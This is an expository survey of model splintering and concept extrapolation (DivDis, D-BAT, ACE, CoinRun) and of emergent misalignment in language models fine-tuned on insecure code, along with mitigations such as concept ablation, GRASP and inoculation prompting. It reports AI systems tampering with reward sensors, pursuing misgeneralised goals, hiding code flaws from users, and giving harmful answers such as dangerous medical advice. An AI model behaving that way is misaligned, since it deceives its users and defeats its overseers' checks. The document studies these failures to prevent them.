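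This approach is meant to handle wishes that leave most of their content unstated. In another example from Yudkowsky, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. Examples of the mother outside the building would share many other features, such as her being alive, breathing and free of pain, and the genie would try to preserve those. Examples of cured cancer patients would likewise share a longer life, but also some incidental features, such as paying more tax. A person would have to tell the AI to ignore the incidental features, because correlation alone cannot separate them from the ones people want.

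### Why study transitions

Armstrong argues that AI safety researchers often start with an ideal, such as AIXI's set of all possible programs, and then ask how well a practical system approximates it. He thinks they have neglected the step from one imperfect model to the next.

One of his reasons is that an ideal agent may change models without any sign that something unusual has happened. AIXI can go from programs that imitate classical physics to programs that imitate quantum physics just by shifting probabilities, which it does after every observation. AIXI therefore treats this change like any other update, even though this is when a designer would most want the agent to stop and ask.

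Another reason is that nobody has a complete moral theory to approximate. Some philosophers hope to discover one and others hope to construct one, but neither group could give one to a machine today. People do have partial moral rules and some sense of how to extend them well or badly, as they have had to extend concepts such as honor. We also don't need goals that apply in every possible universe. If human workers remove nearly all the odd objects before a sorting robot sees them, the robot needs to handle only the few that get through. An ideal can also be too narrow, since physics might turn out to allow things that the ideal's designers ruled out.

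The first argument is persuasive as a criticism of AIXI. But Armstrong's own red cube example shows that looking only at the latest transition can also hide an ambiguity. The most important comparison is between the training model and the current one, which may be many steps apart.

Armstrong has doubts about how much the formalism itself achieves. He later recast it in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them, and lists several weaknesses of that version. It does not integrate features or improvements to Q well, which makes changes of model harder to understand than he had wanted. In the AXRP interview he added that the formalism is so general that one can easily construct toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. He was glad that it could express even extreme changes of ontology, but he was unsure whether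 it was useful except as an aid to thinking, and he expected experiments to settle that question.

### New data or new features?

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes safety mechanisms for AI systems that plan in a world model deliberately different from the real world. Commenting on Armstrong's work, Holtman objected that it conflates going out of distribution, which happens to a system, with splintering, which a learning system does to itself. Suppose engineers train a classifier to distinguish cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, and it learns to go by color. If they then show it a white cat, the classifier is outside the conditions of its training, but its features and probabilities have not changed.

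Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for one might work for the other. Holtman replied that it matters for prevention. Engineers can avoid the first problem by controlling the environment or having the system detect unfamiliar inputs, but to avoid the second they have to change how the system learns. He agreed that once either problem has occurred, the remedies might be much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong said he was more interested in what an agent could do for itself without being switched off.

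The formalism can describe both events. Armstrong's definition of a refinement includes the case where the features stay the same and only the set of environments grows, and in the AXRP interview he places everything from a car in a new color to a new physics on one continuum. But the cat example shows a weakness in the test for naturalness. If the classifier's only features are the pixels, "mostly dark" has a short definition and "cat-shaped" an extremely long one. A system that strictly preferred simplicity would accept the color rule, reject the shape rule and report no splintering. To detect the tie, the system needs features in which both rules are simple, so the two kinds of change are more closely connected than Holtman's distinction suggests.

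Holtman also proposes avoiding splintering by defining the reward only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, and making sure that every refined model keeps those features. Like AIXI's reward, this one would survive any change of ontology but remain only a proxy for the state of the world. In Armstrong's formalism, this is another splintered reward. An agent that models both an object's color and its detector's report of that color will find that the two always agreed in training. If it learns that it could tamper with the detector, it has two candidate rewards, one based on the color and one based on the report, and the second rewards tampering.

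### Four definitions

At first Armstrong used "model splintering" for several related things, but in March 2022 he and Rebecca Gorman separated them. Model splintering happens when features or concepts that are valid in one world model break down in the move to another. Value splintering is the special case in which a reward, goal or preference becomes invalid as a result. The corresponding solutions are concept extrapolation, which extends a feature or concept from one world model to another, and value extrapolation, which does the same for a value.

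One of their examples is a safety method by Alex Turner that measures an agent's ability to achieve various goals and is meant to keep that ability from changing much. The measure is a good guide to the agent's power and side effects in typical situations but not in unusual ones, so "power" and "side effects" have splintered. Gorman and Armstrong note that one could equally say that the concepts are intact and only their correlation with the measure has failed. They think both descriptions are possible because most labels stand for collections of correlated features, not for anything more fundamental.

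Model splintering is closely related to underspecification, in which one training process can produce many predictors with similar accuracy. One difference is that the four features of rubes leave the reward underspecified from the start, but the reward splinters only when objects appear, or become possible, on which the candidate rewards disagree.

### Comparison with Lewis's search

In Lewis's terms, the natural refactorings are the candidates, and splintering is the discovery that two good candidates are tied. De Blanc's algorithm picks one of the two gray rooms without reporting the tie, but Armstrong's agent would notice it in step 5 of the search. The follow-up's measure of fit also resembles Lewis's 1984 view. Closeness to the training labels corresponds to making the theory true, simplicity partly plays the role of natural eligibility, and a gain in one can make up for a loss in the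 other. Armstrong's example of a splintered feature, total rest mass in the move from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity, is similar to Field's case of "mass".

The methods differ most in how they handle mistaken judgements. A strict refactoring must agree with the old reward on every old case, so it treats every old judgement as correct. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 objects and, in bad light, calls one blegg a rube. Counting red objects and counting cubes both now fail as refactorings, which leaves only contrived rewards such as "rubes, plus that one blegg". The approximate version allows one error in a thousand, so both sensible rewards qualify again.

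However, it tolerates much less than Lewis does. Suppose a supervisor believes that whales are fish and labels sea creatures accordingly, in a training set where one animal in five is a whale. A reward for counting biological fish would disagree with a fifth of the labels and probably fail the closeness test, while a reward for counting "animals with fins that live in the sea" would pass easily. Lewis starts from general statements about fish, so "whales are fish" can be one false platitude among many true ones, whereas Armstrong's agent starts from verdicts on individual cases, and one false belief can make many of them wrong. *reward splintering as reverse of interpretability* says that an algorithm that must depart from a person's simple model of its task should do so with as little complexity, distortion or manipulation as possible. This resembles Lewis's "slight correction" of a theory,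 but it concerns departures by the algorithm, not errors in the person's model.

Armstrong's account only partly matches Lewis's near-enough condition. It requires a refactored reward to be close enough to the original on the old cases, but not to deserve the original's name in the new model. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist had built a machine with a reward for releasing phlogiston. In modern chemistry, the obvious refactoring is a reward for the amount of oxygen that burning uses up, which fits nearly everything the chemist observed. If this is the only natural refactoring, the reward has not splintered, and the machine keeps burning things. For Lewis, however, "phlogiston" names nothing. Whether the machine should continue depends on why the chemist wanted phlogiston released, which the reward function does not record.

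Armstrong's definitions differ on whether a reward with no natural refactoring has splintered. Under one, a reward has splintered when it has several natural refactorings that disagree, so a reward with none has not splintered. Under another, a reward has splintered whenever it doesn't have exactly one natural refactoring, which doesn't distinguish a tie from a complete failure of reference. An agent would need to tell these apart, because with a tie it can still act where the candidates agree.

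Armstrong leaves open how to generate the candidates (step 3). His definitions range over every possible reward function on the new features. With rubes and bleggs, we can list the plausible ones by hand because the features are few and have names. We have no such list for a neural network trained on photographs, and ordinary training produces only one of the candidates.

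## Classifiers trained to disagree

Suppose a network learns to tell lions from huskies using photographs that always show lions in a desert and huskies in snow. The labels fit both a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background. Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong went to work on concept extrapolation, took this as its first test problem. According to *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?*, the company planned to keep every extension of the training reward that is consistent with training, then pick a safe one.

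There are too many possible extensions to list. 1,000 new photographs can be sorted into lions and huskies in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and a large network could probably produce many of them while still matching the training labels. Armstrong's definitions exclude most of these as unnatural but don't provide a way to find the rest. In 2022, two research groups published methods for finding a few useful candidates by training several classifiers to agree on labeled photographs and disagree on unlabeled ones.

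### How DivDis works

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), needs a labeled training set and a second set of unlabeled photographs from the setting where people will use the classifier. The second set has to include some lions in snow or huskies in deserts, but nobody has to identify them.

The network has a shared body, which turns a photograph into features, and two or more output heads, which each use those features to give their own answer. Every round of training takes a batch of labeled photographs and a batch of unlabeled ones. On the labeled batch, the algorithm measures how far each head's answers are from the labels. On the unlabeled batch, it measures how much each head's answers reveal about the other heads' answers. It also checks that each head gives "lion" and "husky" in roughly the expected proportions, since a head that always answered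 "lion" would reveal nothing about the others and be useless. It then adjusts the network to reduce

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(Pᵢ ‖ P)

Here L(fᵢ) is the loss of head i on the labels, Pᵢ is the proportion of each answer it gives, P is the expected proportion, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights set by hand. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that de Blanc also used. The middle term, I, is the mutual information between two heads, which is zero when their answers are statistically independent.

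Lee and colleagues train the heads to be independent, which is meant to push them towards different features. They rejected making the heads disagree as often as possible, because a head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer still relies on the same feature.

The existing labels are not enough to determine which head is right, so in the second stage the algorithm selects the few unlabeled photographs on which the heads disagree most strongly, and a person labels them. The algorithm then keeps the head that gets most of these right. A single labeled photograph of a lion in snow can be enough to choose between the heads.

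Labeling random photographs also works but is less efficient. If N is the number of heads, Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best two, and δ is the acceptable risk of picking the wrong head, then Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2 · ln(2N / δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough. With two heads and a 5 percent risk, this comes to about 35 labels if the background head is wrong on half the photographs and the animal head is always right. If the background head is wrong on only a tenth of them, it comes to nearly 900. A person could also choose without any new labels by looking at heat maps that show which part of a training photograph each head relies on.

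### A second method, and four photographs

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT. It trains the classifiers one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way, and the second learns to match the labels while disagreeing with the first on each unlabeled photograph. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to "lion", the penalty for one photograph is

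A = −ln( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ )

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two answers differ. If one classifier is 99 percent sure of a lion and the other is 99 percent sure of a husky, the penalty is 0.02. If both are 99 percent sure of a lion, the penalty is 3.9.

To compare the methods, suppose the unlabeled set contains four photographs. The training labels determine how to classify a lion in a desert and a husky in snow. This leaves four ways to classify the other two, so a second classifier could learn any of four rules. The table compares each rule with a first classifier that has learned to classify by background.

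| Photograph | Background | Animal | Lion or desert | Lion and desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert | lion | lion | lion | lion |
| Husky in snow | husky | husky | husky | husky |
| Lion in snow | husky | lion | lion | husky |
| Husky in desert | lion | husky | lion | husky |
| Mutual information with background rule (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Disagreements with background rule | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

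Both methods favor the animal rule here. Its answers are independent of the background rule's, and it disagrees with that rule on two photographs, the most the labels allow. However, D-BAT's penalty also applies to the two ordinary photographs, where the labels require agreement. If the penalty has too much weight, the second classifier can lower the penalty by getting those photographs wrong. Pagliardini and colleagues used weights from one in a million to 1, depending on the network and the data.

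If the unlabeled set doesn't include the two ordinary photographs, D-BAT works perfectly, because the animal rule disagrees with the background rule on every remaining photograph. DivDis does badly. The two rules always give opposite answers, so each determines the other, and their mutual information is one bit, the same as for an exact copy. A head that gave both remaining photographs a 50 percent chance of showing a lion would have zero mutual information with the background head and would pass the check on proportions, although it would have learned nothing about what lions look like in snow. Pagliardini and colleagues criticized DivDis on these grounds. Which penalty is better therefore depends on how often the two features give different labels in the unlabeled data, which the engineers may not know.

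### The first tests

Both groups tested their own methods on data with complete correlation, where a second feature predicts the label perfectly in training. Lee and colleagues created such data from existing benchmarks by removing the examples that broke the correlation. Waterbirds, for example, contains pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, and they kept only the training pictures where bird and background matched. The table gives accuracy on the combination of label and second feature where it was lowest, such as water birds on land.

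| Label | Accompanying feature | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| How two sentences are related | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

Random guessing would get 50 percent in the first two tests and 33 percent in the third, so ordinary training on the birds did far worse than guessing. The comparison favors DivDis, which also had unlabeled pictures from the test setting and 16 extra labels. In a fairer test that gave every method extra labels, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two ways of retraining an ordinary network with 128. Having two classifiers to choose between does not fully explain its advantage. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently and picked the better one, accuracy on the group of birds it handled worst was only 36 percent, presumably because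 both networks had learned the background.

They also tested DivDis on a correlation that arose naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain that doctors have already inserted, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. DivDis improved detection in patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was a much smaller gain than on the birds.

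Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on handwritten digits in which every digit had its own color. An ordinary network learned the colors and recognized 12 percent of digits when the colors were random, while D-BAT's second network recognized 90 percent. In a harder test, each image joined a digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Accuracy on the vehicles rose from 50 to 73 percent when the unlabeled images contained cars and trucks in new combinations with the digits. Accuracy reached only 58 percent when the unlabeled images contained other things, such as frogs and cats.

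### Happy faces

Aligned AI published its own benchmark, HappyFaces. In the labeled images, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces always have "SAD". The unlabeled images include all four combinations of expression and word. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without being told which combination each unlabeled image shows.

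The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a balanced set. Two copies of the word classifier would score 75 percent, because one copy would always be right about the word and the other would be right about the expression half the time. Only a score above 75 percent indicates that a method has separated the features. The benchmark also varies the mix rate, the proportion of unlabeled images where face and word conflict. A low mix rate is harder, and probably more realistic, since a system that has just entered a new environment will have seen few unusual cases. In Aligned AI's own tests, its unpublished method scored 92.5 percent at a mix rate of 10 percent, while DivDis worked best at a mix rate of around 50 percent.

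One reader thought this looked more like a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabeled images into four groups by appearance, use the labels to identify the two familiar groups, and then label the other two "happy" and "sad" in both possible ways. The two assignments would give the two classifiers without any penalty for agreement. The reader did not expect this method to win the benchmark, but it shows how much the task depends on knowing that there are two features with two values each.

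### The coin at the end of the level

The methods so far produce classifiers, but Armstrong's theory is about agents with rewards. Aligned AI's best-known test involved an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past lava and monsters to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. In the test levels the coin can be anywhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal, and CoinRun became a standard test for this.

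In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels. In new levels, it ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall. They then applied the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), which they described only as proprietary. The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to going right and getting the coin.

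Armstrong and colleagues made two agents from these candidates. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. For the other agent, a person looked at two images, each scoring highly under one candidate, and picked the one that showed the right goal. This agent then trained in the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers ran each agent on 50,000 new levels.

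| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.4% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.7% |

The first row shows that an agent can collect the coin in more than half the levels just by bumping into it. The standard agent improves on that figure by 3.6 points and the best ACE agent by 16.2. The agents' behavior is better evidence than the totals, since the ACE agent went back for a coin in the same situation where the standard agent stayed at the wall. The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong, because the best agent still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. Some of those failures may be due to a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. A score for an agent trained in the new levels with the true reward would have helped separate these two causes, but the paper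 doesn't include one.

Fortune (2023) covered the result and compared the problem to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road away from a crosswalk. According to the magazine, the car's training data had shown pedestrians only at crosswalks. Rebecca Gorman, who co-founded Aligned AI and was then its chief executive, told Fortune that ACE was much better at avoiding such false connections. To help there, however, ACE would have needed unlabeled footage of people crossing away from crosswalks, and someone to answer its query before the car encountered such a person on the road.

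### How often the features come apart

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested the two 2022 methods, DivDis and D-BAT, at different mix rates. On images that each joined a digit to a vehicle, DivDis did best when the two were uncorrelated in the unlabeled data, and D-BAT when they always conflicted. At other mix rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. In a simpler task with uncorrelated features, D-BAT's second classifier became the exact inverse of its first, the outcome Lee and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

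The type of network mattered too. Using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. By changing only the unlabeled data, Benoit and colleagues could make one type of network succeed and another do no better than guessing, or the reverse. Which candidates are found therefore depends on what the network learns easily as well as on the penalty.

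*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), which Aligned AI partly funded, is the main recent study of complete correlation. It describes a version of ACE that requires only a minimum mix rate rather than a particular one.

For example, suppose 100 unlabeled photographs show 45 lions in deserts, 45 huskies in snow, and five of each unusual combination. The animal and background rules disagree on 10 of them. The mutual information between the two rules' answers is 0.53 bits, so DivDis would penalize the correct pair of heads and favor heads that disagree on about 50 photographs. D-BAT would favor disagreement on all 100. With a minimum disagreement rate of 10 percent, ACE selects the five photographs where the first head is most likely to answer "husky" and the second "lion", and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently.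 It does the same for the five where the opposite answers are most likely, and applies no penalty to the other 90. As training continues, small initial differences between the heads grow into distinct rules.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlation, at mix rates from 10 to 100 percent. With its minimum set to 10 percent, ACE did better than the other methods when the true rate was 10 percent, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With a minimum of 50 percent, it did best at every rate from 50 percent up and poorly below that. The engineers therefore still have to guess the minimum, but a range of guesses will work. The loss on held-out images can help them choose, because it tends to rise once the minimum exceeds the true rate. This signal was very strong on artificial images and moderate on real ones. Daniels and colleagues chose their cutoff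 for the signal after seeing the test results, and they call the cutoff somewhat ad hoc.

Training the heads to be confident also moves the boundary between "lion" and "husky" away from areas with many photographs and into the gaps between clusters. Daniels and colleagues hope that human concepts have their boundaries in such gaps too, and cite Wentworth's work on natural abstractions for this. This assumption partly plays the role of Lewis's eligibility. Fit to the labels does not favor the animal rule over "lion or desert", but the animal rule may follow a real division between kinds of image.

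Other recent studies address related problems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that process both images and text on examples of many misleading correlations. Training on more kinds of correlation made the models better at handling unseen kinds, but also worse on ordinary images. They may have learned a new shortcut, such as distrusting the obvious answer. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) noted that the computation required has been an obstacle for methods that train models to disagree. *DIVERSE*, by Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), could produce candidates with much less computation. It starts from one trained network and, without retraining it, searches for modified versions that are equally accurate but make different predictions. But equal accuracy on familiar images doesn't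 ensure that a candidate extends sensibly to new ones.

### Missing cases and useless differences

All of these methods fail if the unlabeled data never separates the features. If every unlabeled lion is in a desert, the animal and background rules agree on every photograph, so no penalty can distinguish them. Image generators might supply some of the missing cases, since a generator trained only on correlated features can sometimes produce new combinations of them. It is harder to see how this would work for an agent whose whole model of the world is about to change, because the agent cannot collect data that separates two quantities if it has not yet conceived of one of them.

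Engineers must also decide how many heads to use. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. Four heads did better than two, but on the hardest picture even the best head was right only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. A network trained directly on that picture could reach 69 percent. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from more than two heads in their tests, and extra heads did not make up for unsuitable unlabeled data. Adding heads also quickly increases the number of ways they can disagree. With F heads and two possible answers, there are 2ᶠ − 2 combinations in which at least two heads disagree, which is 2 for two heads and 1,022 for ten. The basic form of ACE requires a minimum rate for each combination.

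Heads can also disagree in useless ways. Suppose the unlabeled photographs come from a newer camera with slightly sharper images. A second classifier could learn to predict the label that the background suggests in blurry photographs and the opposite label in sharp ones. It would match every training label and disagree with the first classifier on every unlabeled photograph, without using any feature of the animals. This rule has the same form as "grue", with the change of camera in place of the date. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail like this when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning a second feature. Daniels and colleagues list disagreement based on unrelated features as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. They suggest adding a penalty that makes the network represent the old and new images similarly, so that the camera is harder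 to detect.

The published scores partly hide this problem because, in most of these tests, the researchers knew which two features they had correlated and used the correct answers to match each head to a feature or to pick the best head. Someone using the method on a new task would have only the heads and would have to work out what each one detected.

### Choosing a head

These methods generate candidates, which is step 3 of Lewis's search. They also reveal ties (step 5), because when two heads confidently disagree about a photograph, the labels fit two rules equally well and the difference between the rules matters.

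A system can sometimes act without choosing between equally good candidates. Averaging D-BAT's classifiers gives a confident answer where they agree and an uncertain one where they don't. This resembles Field's treatment of a term with two partial referents. Pagliardini and colleagues trained such a group on five kinds of image and then showed it unfamiliar kinds. Most of its predictions had a probability below 0.7, while ordinary groups of networks often gave probabilities above 0.9. The prudent CoinRun agent also averages its candidates, but averaging rewards does not always make an agent cautious. The agent will pursue something that one candidate rewards very highly even if the other rates it as slightly bad.

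Otherwise someone has to choose between the two heads. Armstrong and colleagues expect that an agent will eventually be able to choose for itself, but they leave this to later work. Daniels and colleagues' test of ACE on language models suggests one way to reduce the need for human labels. The benchmark has several sensors that report whether an outcome is good, and someone may have tampered with them to hide a bad one. Tampering never makes a good outcome look bad, so when the two heads disagree, the one that predicts a bad outcome must be the one tracking the actual outcome. With this assumption built in, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method on one of two tasks, even though only the other method used the fact that partly successful tampering leaves the sensors in conflict. The assumption works like one of Lewis's platitudes, because it is a general statement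 about tampering that selects a candidate when individual labels could not.

### When the labels are wrong, or no head is right

Like Armstrong's refactorings, these methods treat the training labels as correct, though in practice they tolerate a few errors. In the original version of Waterbirds, bird and background conflict in 5 percent of the training pictures. If we wanted a background classifier, the labels on those pictures would all be wrong. ACE with a minimum of 50 percent still produced a head that identified the background correctly 91 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for DivDis. But if a supervisor has labeled every whale as a fish, every head will learn the same mistake, so disagreement between heads won't reveal it.

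The methods also lack a version of the near-enough condition (step 6), and the usual way of choosing a head makes this hard to notice. Suppose a medium labels photographs of houses as haunted or not, and all the houses labelled haunted in the training set are old and stand in fog. One head learns to detect age and the other learns to detect fog. The algorithm then selects a new photograph for the medium to label, showing an old house with no fog. Exactly one head will match the medium's label, whatever it is, so that head will have a perfect score after one label.

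More labels would help. If the medium's answers have nothing to do with age or fog, each head should be right about half the time, so we could add a rule that rejects both heads unless one gets at least 12 of 16 labels right. At least one of two irrelevant heads would still pass about 8 percent of the time. DivDis has no such rule, and returns the more accurate head even if it got only nine right.

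A rule like this would detect a case where neither head predicts the answers, but it would miss one where the word refers to nothing real. If the medium consistently calls old houses haunted, the age head will get all 16 labels right. It will have learned how the medium uses the word, but not that a haunted house is supposed to contain a ghost, because the labels don't contain that information.

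## Steering what a fine-tuned language model generalises

The same ambiguity arises on a larger scale in large language models. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, so it already represents concepts like deceit, carelessness and teaching before engineers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Several of these concepts may fit the examples equally well, just as both the animal and the background fitted the photographs of lions. Whichever concept the model comes to rely on also affects its answers on other subjects.

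### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every reply in this data contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. But the fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among these answers.

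A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so nonsense doesn't count. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the researchers picked the eight afterwards because those questions showed interesting behavior, so 6 percent is probably the better guide to ordinary questions. When the prompts resembled coding tasks, the rate rose from 20 to 65 percent.

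### The same code, requested for a class

The researchers also trained one comparison model on secure code and another on the same insecure replies, but with users who asked for vulnerable code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests.

The insecure replies were identical in both datasets, so the code alone cannot explain the harmful answers. The request changes which general rules fit the examples. In the original data the users presumably wanted safe code, so "harm the user without telling them" fits well and "do what the user wants" does not. In the teaching data the users wanted flawed code, so "do what the user wants" fits every example, and the model already followed that rule. A third rule, "write insecure code in coding tasks and behave normally otherwise", fits both datasets.

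Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe the effect in terms of personas, the kinds of speaker a model can imitate. If x is a prompt, y an answer and p a persona, then

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

On their account, fine-tuning on insecure code makes a malicious persona more likely for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to code.

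Some invented numbers show how much the user's request could matter. Suppose the odds that the speaker is malicious rather than well-meaning start at one to a million. If a malicious speaker hides a flaw in half of their replies, and a well-meaning one leaves a flaw by accident in one reply out of twenty, each flawed reply multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. The odds are even after six flawed replies, and the training set contains 6,000. But if the user has asked for a flaw, both speakers might supply one nine times in ten. Each flawed reply then multiplies the odds by 1, so they stay at one to a million however many examples there are.

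Nobody has shown that training carries out this calculation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that the "malicious persona" is a vague explanation that treats models too much like people, and argues for explaining the effect through the training data. An explanation based on the data must still account for the difference the request makes.

Framing can also matter without any training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment that put eight pieces of bad financial advice into a model's prompt. Of the model's scored answers to other questions, 32.4 percent were misaligned when the advice appeared as examples of the assistant's replies, compared with 0.7 percent when the same text appeared as documents.

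The teaching requests protect a model less well than the original tests suggested. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and found almost no misalignment on ordinary prompts. When they reworded the questions to sound like requests for class materials, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the same reworded questions.

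On a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B, the contrast in behavior disappeared. Nadaf found misaligned answers at rates of 1.8 to 5.2 percent after training on the original data and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the teaching data. A more sensitive measurement, however, showed that the first training step on the original data moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the teaching data did.

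### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, scoring over a million answers. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both of their training runs. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the coding skill. The length of training can therefore help determine whether a model learns the narrow rule or the broad one from the same examples.

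*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the effect brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model, but this depended largely on the lengths of the replies in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. These problems make it hard to compare percentages from different studies, but they matter less for comparisons within one study, such as the one between the original and teaching requests on GPT-4o.

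### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to stop a model from relying on an unwanted concept during training. It has four steps.

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, so that the unwanted behavior appears.
2. Look for directions in the model's internal activity that are associated with the change. One version uses principal component analysis and another uses a sparse autoencoder.
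3. Have a person work out what each direction represents and choose the ones that belong to the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, removing the chosen directions from its internal activity throughout training.

If h is the list of numbers that represents the activity at some point in the network, and d is an unwanted direction of length 1, the last step replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · d) d

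For example, if h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). Training cannot lower the loss by using d, so it has to fit the examples another way.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare the results on a 32-billion-parameter coding model with those of their own method, GRASP. The task is to write insecure code, so a high score in the last column means the model learned the task. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code 39.9 percent of the time.

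| Method | How it finds the direction | Misaligned answers | Insecure code in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | A person chooses | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | A person chooses | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | Largest change in the weights | 0.0% | 92.3% |

These misalignment rates exclude incoherent answers. Including those answers changes the rate for ordinary fine-tuning to 59.1 percent.

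Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that concept ablation removes too much. The original model may need its concept of malice for legitimate tasks, such as recognizing an attack, so they would remove only the new link between malice and writing code. GRASP fine-tunes the model once and finds the largest consistent change in each set of weights. It then fine-tunes the original model again and blocks any change in that direction, without deleting what was already there.

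The method needs no labels, but it assumes that the unwanted trait causes the largest consistent change and that the wanted task causes many smaller, more varied changes. If engineers wanted to teach something equally uniform, such as always answering in Spanish, GRASP might remove that instead. Its inventors suggest inspecting the directions before removing them, but this again requires human judgement.

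They also tested GRASP on a less dramatic trait, political leaning. Fine-tuning a small model on financial posts from Reddit, most of them right-leaning, raised its probability of giving a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, the probability rose only to 0.397, and the model's financial advice had more substance than after ordinary fine-tuning.

Blocking one direction may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) adds a training penalty for strengthening a small set of features linked to misalignment. On average across six kinds of training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93 percent and performance on the trained task by about 4 percent. After longer training, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features.

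### Explaining the trait during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of intervening inside the model. Two groups published it at about the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to school math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned to write in both Spanish and capitals. When they trained a model with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, then tested it without the instruction, it answered in English, though still often in capitals.

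Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. The loss for a reply is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that reply. Suppose an instruction raises the probability of answering in Spanish from 0.001 to 0.95. The part of the loss due to Spanish then falls from 6.9 to 0.05, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The model still gives capitals a low probability, so training makes it write in capitals in general.

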